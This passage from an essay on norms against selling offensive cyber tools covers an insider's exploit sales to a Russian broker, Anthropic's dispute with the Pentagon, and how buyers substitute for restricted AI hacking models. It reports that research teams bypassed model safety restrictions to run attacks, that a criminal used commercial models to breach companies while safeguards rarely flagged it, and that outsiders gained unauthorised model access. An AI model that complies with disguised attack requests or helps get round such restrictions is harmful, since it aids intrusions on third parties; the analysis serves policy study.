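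One case can't show how often people break the rule, but the shock in the industry suggests that sales to Russia by someone in his position are rare, or at least that colleagues thought so. Zero Day also reports that other developers of tools for NATO governments had sold to buyers outside the alliance, but that they were generally independent researchers selling their own work to friendly countries such as Israel or the United Arab Emirates. The norm against selling to Russia therefore seems fairly strong, though some developers count friendly governments outside NATO as "allies".

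Even a rare breach matters a great deal, because an exploit can be copied. A hostile buyer can get the same tools from one disloyal employee with access to everything as from a company with no loyal employees.

Williams lost the respect of his profession, but only after the FBI exposed him. His lawyer said that friends had abandoned him and colleagues shunned him. Before he was exposed, his colleagues did not know what he was doing, and he was in charge of finding the culprit. The investigators had powers that a profession lacks, including search warrants and access to financial records.

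The penalties can be compared in money as well. A seller who thinks only about money is deterred when the probability of getting caught, p, multiplied by the loss if caught, L, exceeds the gain, G:

p × L > G

If G is the $4 million in the contracts and exposure would cost Williams ten more years at his 2024 pay of about $775,000, the loss of his career alone would deter him only if p were above 52 per cent. Adding $11.3 million in court-ordered payments lowers that threshold to 21 per cent, without counting prison. These assumptions are crude, because someone rejected by one employer can often find another, and Williams was clearly not calculating carefully by the end. But they show why disapproval has to be very likely or combined with other penalties to deter people when the sums are this large.

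The criminal case depended on theft, so a freelancer who had sold her own exploit to Operation Zero in 2022 could not have faced the same charge. But on the day of the sentencing, the Treasury and State departments sanctioned the broker, its director Sergey Zelenyuk, and several people and companies connected with it. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes this as the first enforcement of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets, and the Treasury also used its existing powers over cyberattacks. Since then, it has generally been illegal for Americans to do business with Operation Zero, even to sell exploits they wrote themselves.

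It is too early to know whether the sanctions have reduced what Operation Zero can buy. The broker pays in cryptocurrency, and Zelenyuk had already set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, which The Hacker News says was probably meant to get around restrictions on Russian bank accounts. Another of the sanctioned people had founded a second brokerage that advertised rewards for exploits against American software. Operation Zero says it sells only outside NATO. According to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber* (2026), it passed the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom officials haven't named.

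Some activists responded to the case by asking whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren replies that governments can't realistically do all the work in-house. The National Security Agency and the FBI are reluctant to share tools, because the NSA wants to keep its best ones secret for years while the FBI may have to defend its methods in court. Many smaller agencies lack the staff to build their own. He expects governments to demand better personnel security from contractors instead. That would probably achieve more than another appeal to loyalty, though he accepts that secrets sometimes leak from intelligence agencies too.

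An ally can also lose control of an exploit after an honest sale. In 2025, Google's researchers tracked a kit called Coruna, which contained 23 exploits for iPhones. A spyware vendor's customer used it first, in targeted attacks. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake financial sites to steal cryptocurrency. Apple had already fixed the flaws in newer versions of its software, but the kit still worked on phones whose owners hadn't updated them.

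Two former L3Harris employees told Franceschi-Bicchierai that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna (*L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, 2026). That doesn't show that Williams leaked it, since prosecutors have never said which products he sold. Google could not establish how the kit spread, but suspects an active second-hand market. Another iPhone exploit chain, DarkSword, also spread this way. According to Google, several spyware vendors and suspected state groups, including the Russian group that had used Coruna, have used DarkSword since November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

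## What AI researchers and developers refuse to do, and who supplied it instead

AI researchers and companies have norms about what to publish, which military uses to allow and which customers to serve, but they mostly don't refuse to build dangerous capabilities. In the best-documented refusals, the American military already had other suppliers, and there is little evidence that it lost much capability.

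### What the norms forbid

The debate about withholding AI research began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, note that OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published the code so that others could prepare defences. Later that year, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile.

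Computer security conferences now set conditions on publishing attack research. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares the 2026 rules of six leading conferences, all of which may reject papers that neglect ethics. USENIX Security has the strictest rules. Authors must identify who could be harmed, weigh the harm against the benefits, and either describe their safeguards or list the risks they have not addressed. Rejection is a real penalty, but none of these rules forbids building an attack tool.

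AI researchers appear to widely support the norm against weapons work, at least for lethal autonomous weapons, the most extreme case. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on such weapons, but objected much less to other military work, particularly logistics. A strong majority also wanted institutions to review research for possible harms before publication. The survey is old, though, and it is easier for researchers to disapprove of a colleague's work than to give up a contract of their own.

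There is less sign of a norm against helping one's own government hack. Anthropic, the company best known for refusing the Pentagon, allowed it to use the AI model Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This resembles Trenchant's rule of selling exploits only to allied governments.

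Developers now have little room to restrict how a military customer uses their AI. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A company that insists on narrower terms loses the customer unless the Pentagon makes an exception.

### Attack tools that researchers built anyway

The first version of Happe and Cito's review, from June 2025, covered 15 prototypes that used language models for offensive security. Thirteen of the papers describing them discussed ethics. The researchers mostly justified building them by saying that the work would give more people access to security testing or prepare defenders for attackers who use AI.

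A later version covers 54 papers published between 2023 and 2026. Each describes an agent, a system in which a model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack, such as breaking into a machine and then gaining more control over it. The table gives the main results.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Measures to stop the agent doing damage during the experiment | 49 (91%) |
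| That others could misuse the tool | 31 (57%) |
| Public release of the code or of the attack prompts | 27 (50%) |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 (31%) |
| A specific measure against misuse | 8 (15%) |
| Withholding the code, or limiting access to it, for security reasons | 4 (7%) |

The last row is the most direct measure of a norm of withholding, and the number is very low. Another 23 papers didn't mention whether the tool was available. Some of the researchers may have held their tools back out of caution, but others may not have got round to publishing them.

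Researchers who recognised the risk of misuse were somewhat more likely to help defenders. Of the papers that mentioned misuse, 52 per cent offered defenders at least general advice, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. For specific measures, the figures were 23 and 4 per cent, but the sample was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

The norm of coordinated disclosure also did not extend to the AI models themselves. The one team that found a new software flaw reported it to the maker. Nine teams bypassed a model's safety restrictions to make it carry out attacks, and Happe and Cito found no sign that any of them told the model's developer how they had done it.

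The review includes only papers whose authors built an attack agent, so it can't show how many researchers refuse to build one. It does show that researchers who built one could discuss ethics without giving up much. Most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules, so practice may improve. Happe and Cito are sceptical because researchers can satisfy most of the rules by writing about possible harm, and 19 of the 54 papers were preprints, which no conference had to accept.

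### Whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

Researchers who release attack tools often argue, as advocates of full disclosure did, that attackers will find the flaws anyway and defenders need to know about them. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that this argument depends on facts about software flaws that may not hold for AI. They ask whether a publication helps people cause harm more than it helps others prevent it, setting aside the other benefits of open science.

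Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. It does little for attackers who would have discovered the result themselves or learned it from one another, who don't read research, or who lack the money and skill to use it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea is most useful to highly skilled attackers, code helps less skilled ones, and trained parameters help people who can't afford to train a model.

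Researchers sometimes add that another group will soon publish the same thing, a version of the excuse that someone else will sell the exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this when deciding and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Glover thought this kind of question didn't help one person deciding alone. It is more useful for choosing a norm, because a norm is meant to change what many people do at once.

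A publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, enough of them work on the problem, and they can find a remedy and distribute it easily. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe also think attackers are quite likely to find software flaws independently. The low rate of public disclosure that Ablon and Bogart found weakens that assumption, though it doesn't count flaws that others rediscovered and kept secret.

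In other fields, publishing an attack helps defenders much less. Some viruses still have no vaccine, so publishing how to make one of these viruses would help attackers more than defenders. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter.

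Many harmful uses of AI exploit human habits, which are hard to patch. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. The scam worked because people recognise one another by voice and can't easily stop. Software that detects fake voices might need to monitor ordinary calls, and would wrongly flag some of them. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

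Some governments could do the research themselves, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers. Many other attackers lack the staff and computing power to do so. The defenders are often large technology companies, which are quite likely to discover the same things without help. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

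The lessons of disclosure apply better to the software flaws a model finds than to the model itself. The software's makers can patch the flaws, and a defender can run the same model before an attacker does. But developers can't recall a copied model, and it may find flaws faster than the owners of old routers install updates.

### The argument for teaching AI agents to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders should deliberately build agents that can attack. Their case starts with the cost of skilled labour. Good exploits take so much work that criminals either concentrate on valuable targets or use crude tools against everyone. An attack pays when

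p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker expects to gain from the victim, and C is the cost of one attempt. Suppose a small company is worth $2,000 to a criminal. An attempt that costs $1,000 in labour has to succeed more than half the time, while an automated attempt costing $2 has to succeed only slightly more than once in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agent needn't be an expert hacker to be profitable, and why software that was once too obscure to attack may become a target.

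Zhuo and colleagues then argue that developers can't prevent this by making their own models refuse. A model can still reason about code after developers remove exploits from its training data. An attacker can disguise a request or divide it into harmless-looking steps. Anyone who controls an open-weight model can retrain it to comply, and the developer's filters and account checks no longer apply.

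As an alternative, they propose that researchers create tests that cover every stage of an attack, then train agents on simulated networks, where it is easy to measure whether an exploit worked. The strongest agents would stay inside isolated, closely monitored copies of real systems. Defenders would use the results to train other models that only detect and repair flaws, and could safely release those models. The proposal rejects a norm against building offensive capabilities but relies on a norm against releasing them. This is compatible with much of what Shevlane and Dafoe say, because they discuss publishing research, not whether to do it.

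Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable AI tools, and reply that early phishing kits made money despite being unreliable. They accept that AI progress might stall, but think existing models already strain defences. They treat the difficulty of training expert agents as a more serious problem, because records of real attacks are scarce and agents handle specialist security tools poorly.

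That last obstacle has turned out smaller than they expected. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that by April, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. A commercial developer had built a strong offensive capability about two months after they called for one, so a norm against building such models wasn't preventing it.

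The weakest part of the proposal is containment. Peter Williams copied exploits from Trenchant's isolated network, and an insider could try to copy a model's parameters the same way. The stolen model could keep finding new flaws after software makers had patched the old ones. Keeping offensive agents in a laboratory may still be better than leaving defenders unprepared, but only if the laboratory is much better at stopping insiders than Trenchant was.

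### Google leaves Project Maven and returns to military work

In 2017, the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone video with machine learning, and Google supplied some of the technology. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

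The protest is among the clearest cases of employees changing what a large technology company sold. It worked because Google depended on staff who could easily find other jobs and could publicly embarrass the company. An exploit broker's suppliers are scattered and anonymous, and have no comparable leverage over the broker.

The Pentagon kept Project Maven going after Google left. Other companies were already working on it, and by the end of 2019 the press was reporting that Palantir, a data analysis company, had taken over Google's part. Google had honoured its existing contract, so the Pentagon had months to prepare. No public test compares the software before and after Google left, so any loss of quality is impossible to estimate. Maven later became a much larger system for sorting and analysing intelligence, but it might have progressed faster with Google's engineers.

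In February 2025, Google removed the promise to avoid weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after making it. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that July to develop AI for national security work. According to Axios, Google has since signed a deal to let the Pentagon use its Gemini model in classified operations. The 2018 protest therefore delayed Google's full participation in military AI for several years, while the Pentagon bought from others.

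### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned only two uses of Claude: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users prohibited both uses. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

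Anthropic refused partly because it believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. It also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its values. The Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, says Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to one of the prohibitions if officials telephoned for permission. If he is right, Anthropic didn't rule out that use in every case but wanted some control over it.

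The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch the model off. Exploit developers who license their work have the same problem. If the two prohibitions had stayed in the contract, violating them would have been a breach, but Anthropic might never have learned of it.

Hegseth met with Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage by adversaries. Or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for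 national defence. A government could hardly make such threats against anonymous freelancers abroad who sell it exploits.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The Pentagon had gone well beyond switching suppliers, even though Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

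Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Netzwoche's *US-Gericht stoppt Einstufung von Anthropic als Sicherheitsrisiko* (2026) reported that a federal court in California had suspended the measures. On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Officials had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings they couldn't inspect. The judge also noted that, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal.

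The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the second designation while it reviewed the challenge, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). At a later hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

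On 25 September, those two judges upheld the designation and the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to reconsider, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

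According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Colleagues enforce a norm by penalizing people who supply a capability, but here the buyer penalized a company for refusing, which could discourage other developers who share Anthropic's concerns.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

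OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The timing suggests that the dispute at least hastened the deal, but OpenAI, Google and xAI had all won Pentagon agreements the previous July. Michael later said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon would probably have bought from several of these companies eventually, even if Anthropic had accepted its terms.

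Removing Claude took much longer than announcing a replacement. On 5 March, the Pentagon ordered its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by around 1 September. According to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026), the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems in June. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

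The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, Prensa Libre reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The removal missed its deadline because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026). So the full replacement took about seven months. That shows how much work it took to switch, but the Pentagon wasn't without AI, because it could keep using Claude during the changeover.

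Smaller companies also saw an opportunity. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported in April that generals and investors had begun calling defence AI start-ups. Those calls don't show that the start-ups won contracts, and the companies known to have taken over Claude's work were Anthropic's large rivals. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, on 31 August. Gemini had joined earlier, but not in response to the February break.

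The evidence on quality is thin and comes partly from people with an interest in the answer. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and written the memorandum calling it a risk, said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He may also have been comparing new ChatGPT models with an older Claude. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features on GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to email, rather than the models available there.

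The government apparently found rival models good enough for ordinary analysis, but its behaviour suggests that agencies still wanted Anthropic's best model for finding software flaws. After blacklisting the company, the government kept discussing access to that model, Mythos. According to Axios, the National Security Agency was among a few agencies that already had it, while OpenAI was promoting a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

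Economic theory suggests that losing one AI supplier should matter less than losing exploit developers, because a company with enough computing power can serve a new customer by running more copies of its model, whereas an expert can't write twice as many exploits. In the supply and demand model with four equal suppliers and a demand elasticity of 0.3, if one supplier refuses and the supply elasticity is 7.2, the buyer gets about 1 per cent less and the price rises 4 per cent. If the supply elasticity is 0.2, the buyer gets 16 per cent less. AI is probably closer to the first case unless the company that refuses has a model nobody else can match.

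None of this shows that the Pentagon has used AI for the two purposes Anthropic prohibited. The replacement models took over Claude's existing work, most of which Anthropic had been happy to support. Rivals may also have their own restrictions. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. If the Pentagon had no immediate plans for either use, the refusal prevented nothing in the short term and Anthropic lost a great deal by it. If it did have such plans, their success depends on what the other companies' contracts and models allow in practice, most of which is secret.

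### A buyer that can switch and a seller that advertises

US Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's hacking operations, wants to make the next replacement easier. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, told Axios in April 2026 that the command was building systems that could switch between models from any developer. He said operators might even want an open-source Chinese model, and that he was "zero percent concerned about politics". That year was the first in which the command had money set aside for AI.

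Novotny described a plan and didn't name a supplier that had refused or been replaced. A Chinese model might be less capable or harder to trust, and switching to it would still take testing. But a buyer that designs its systems to allow switching loses less when any one developer withdraws. Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems took months, and Cyber Command is trying to avoid that kind of dependence. Such a buyer would have no alternative only if nearly every good supplier refused, including those who publish open-weight models.

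Twenty, an American start-up, openly sells AI systems for attacking adversaries' networks. In June 2026, it raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to The Next Web's *A startup that builds offensive cyber weapons just became a $1bn unicorn*. Its chief executive, Joseph Lin, said the company was "founded to industrialize cyber warfare". Earlier investors include In-Q-Tel, a fund linked to the CIA.

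Twenty did not fill a gap left by Anthropic. Former military hackers and security professionals founded the company in autumn 2024, and by the following summer it had signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). The Pentagon didn't ask Anthropic to drop its restrictions until months later, and Anthropic hadn't refused offensive cyber work. Outsiders can't judge whether Twenty's products are better or worse than what the military would otherwise use, because the company won't describe its contracts in detail.

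Twenty is more informative about stigma. Most security start-ups still market defence, perhaps because they are somewhat reluctant to be associated with attack and because more customers want protection. But Twenty is openly offensive and has attracted mainstream investors, and disapproval evidently hasn't stopped it from hiring. Its staff include veterans of Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, for whom building attack tools for the American government was already a respectable job.

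## How buyers get round restrictions on AI capabilities

When exploit sellers shun a customer, the customer can usually still buy by offering more money, as Operation Zero did. A buyer shut out of the best AI model can turn to substitutes instead. These are often cheaper, but they are older or weaker, so a restriction on AI mainly delays the buyer.

Unlike an exploit, a model can also keep finding new flaws for its buyer after software makers patch the old ones. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, which an exploit seller can't do after handing over the code.

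### Another developer's model

The quickest substitute for a restricted model is a rival's product. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and it was nearly as good on some tests.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview also managed three. The network has no active defenders, so these scores don't show how either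 model would do against a company that was watching for intruders.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, mostly of how well a model writes exploits. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A buyer who could only get GPT-5.5 was therefore four or five months behind a buyer with Mythos Preview. That figure is rough, since the 90 per cent interval for Mythos Preview's lead over the trend runs from 3 to 13 months.

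The gap may be much smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners before trying Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in recognising which flaws are real and serious.

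Safeguards should make a rival's public model a worse substitute for a restricted one than its test scores suggest, but they did little to stop one criminal. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren points out that criminal hacking and legitimate security testing look the same to a developer that doesn't know what the user intends. The case of one careless attacker doesn't show how many others the safeguards deterred, but attackers evidently didn't need Mythos Preview for routine break-ins in early 2026.

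### Open-weight models

Open-weight models reach a given capability later than closed ones, but nobody can withdraw them once they are released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models were six to ten months behind.

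AISI also estimated in February that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks about 36 to 55 per cent as long as the leader's.

The open models cost much less to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28, so a buyer could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The lower price helps only with work V4-Pro can do, and on "The Last Ones" V4-Pro did worse than a second-rank Anthropic model that was seven months older.

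Uren argued in June that such progress had made the debate about restricting Mythos pointless, and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model of that quality on a desktop computer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published the following month by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, suggests that he was right about routine hacking but premature about exploits. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took over "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so it can sometimes attack a small, badly defended network by itself.

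Kimi K3 did much worse at writing exploits. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any code they like, while the leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't block any of its attempts.

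The gap between open and closed models looks smaller on long attacks. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly tested model scored zero on one suite of such attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, an open model, did the same by summer. A buyer who wanted to move through a poorly protected network therefore had to wait months for an open substitute, but a buyer who wanted a new browser exploit still had none in July.

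Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so few people could run it at their desks. But a government or a spyware firm could easily afford the hardware.

Rivals may also be able to copy some of a closed model's abilities despite restrictions on it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly "distilling" Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. The Decoder considers the uneven results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 consistent with that. Distillation might well pass on ordinary skills better than those the original model's safeguards block, but Kimi K3's low scores on exploits could have other causes, so they don't prove the accusation.

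### Borrowed access and criminal services

Tech Brew (2026) reports that members of a group on the chat service Discord began using Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it for some 40 organisations. They got in partly because one of them worked for a contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and they still had access about two weeks later. They reportedly didn't use the model for attacks. Like Peter Williams, the contractor's employee was an insider, and every organisation that joins a restricted programme adds more insiders.

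Borrowed access gives the buyer the original model at full quality, but it is unreliable. The developer can close the account at any time, and until then it may be able to see what the user is doing. An intelligence agency would be revealing its targets to a foreign company. These problems should keep the price of resold accounts down, at least for buyers who need secrecy or plan to use the model for a long time.

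A criminal service that puts its own brand on someone else's model can't outperform that model. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could subscribe to in 2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model then two years old. A service built on a newer commercial model would be better but could suddenly lose its access. Running costs needn't be high, since a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The man Uren describes used ordinary commercial models, so these services may mostly sell convenience and a promise not to ask questions.

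### How long Mythos Preview stayed scarce

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release. The new model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The table lists this release and the other main substitutes.

| Date in 2026 | Substitute | Time since 7 April | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
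| 7 April | Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview | None | Anthropic could end it |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Under a month | Weaker at writing exploits |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 9 weeks | Safeguards on some requests |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | 14 weeks | Much weaker at writing exploits |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | 7 months | Moonshot had removed attack material |

The restriction created no scarcity for routine break-ins. Legitimate researchers who wanted help with difficult exploits waited about three months at most. In July, the security company Hacktron tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* reports that the model's most powerful version wrote a full exploit for the part of Chrome that handles web pages, with limited human prompting. Opus 4.6 had done far worse in a similar test three months earlier.

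The restriction lasted longest for buyers who needed top-level exploit writing and couldn't use a commercial model, because they would fail its identity checks or didn't want its developer to see what they were doing. Kimi K3 couldn't finish a single Chrome exploit in July, so these buyers probably waited at least three and a half months. They may have waited seven months if Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good as Mythos Preview.

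The delay was only a few months, but defenders were using the model throughout. In April, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May 262 per cent more. Some of that increase came from spending, as Epoch AI warns, because Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with a budget that size.

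Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most attackers and also helped defenders fix flaws that later models would have found. Silently refusing to sell an exploit, by contrast, leaves the flaw in place. The fixes remain useful after other developers catch up, provided people install them.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Access controls are useless once a developer publishes a model's weights, so Moonshot tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro learned by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published its weights on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing the material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor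 had scored 33 per cent.

The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which might matter to someone who needs many steps in a row to succeed. But the new model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor. This fits Zhuo and colleagues' warning that removing exploits from training data wouldn't be enough. People who download the weights can also retrain the model on whatever Moonshot left out.

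Moonshot's decision is still a notable example of the norm, because a Chinese company in a close race with American rivals accepted a lower score to make its model less useful to attackers. It may have wanted to avoid trouble with regulators, or thought customers would approve. However, one round of general progress added far more hacking ability than the restriction removed.

### What a novice can do for twenty dollars

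AI first affects the exploit trade through people who could never have written an exploit. RAND had earlier given people with varying technical skills eight hours to solve hacking puzzles with help from the best chatbots of August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs by itself. They tested it with two public models, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each puzzle in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers wrote simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze. In one case, a model used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. A machine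 that nobody has cleaned up after an attack may therefore be cheaper to attack again.

Sperisen and colleagues infer that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That seems right for known flaws, but the study's puzzles are little guide to hardened targets. They had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and solving them is far easier than writing a zero-day exploit for a new iPhone. The grey market's main customers gain little from novices who can exploit unpatched systems.

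The result is a bigger problem for a norm that works through reputation, because novices have no professional reputation to lose. Restricting the strongest model doesn't help much either, since the models that solved the puzzles were already on sale to the public.

### Cheap reports and expensive exploits

Cheaper bug-finding needn't make exploits cheap. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving, ranking and fixing flaws. They complain that people use "bug" for products with very different prices, from an unchecked report to a reliable exploit chain. The cost of one confirmed flaw is

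C = (G + V) / (N × s)

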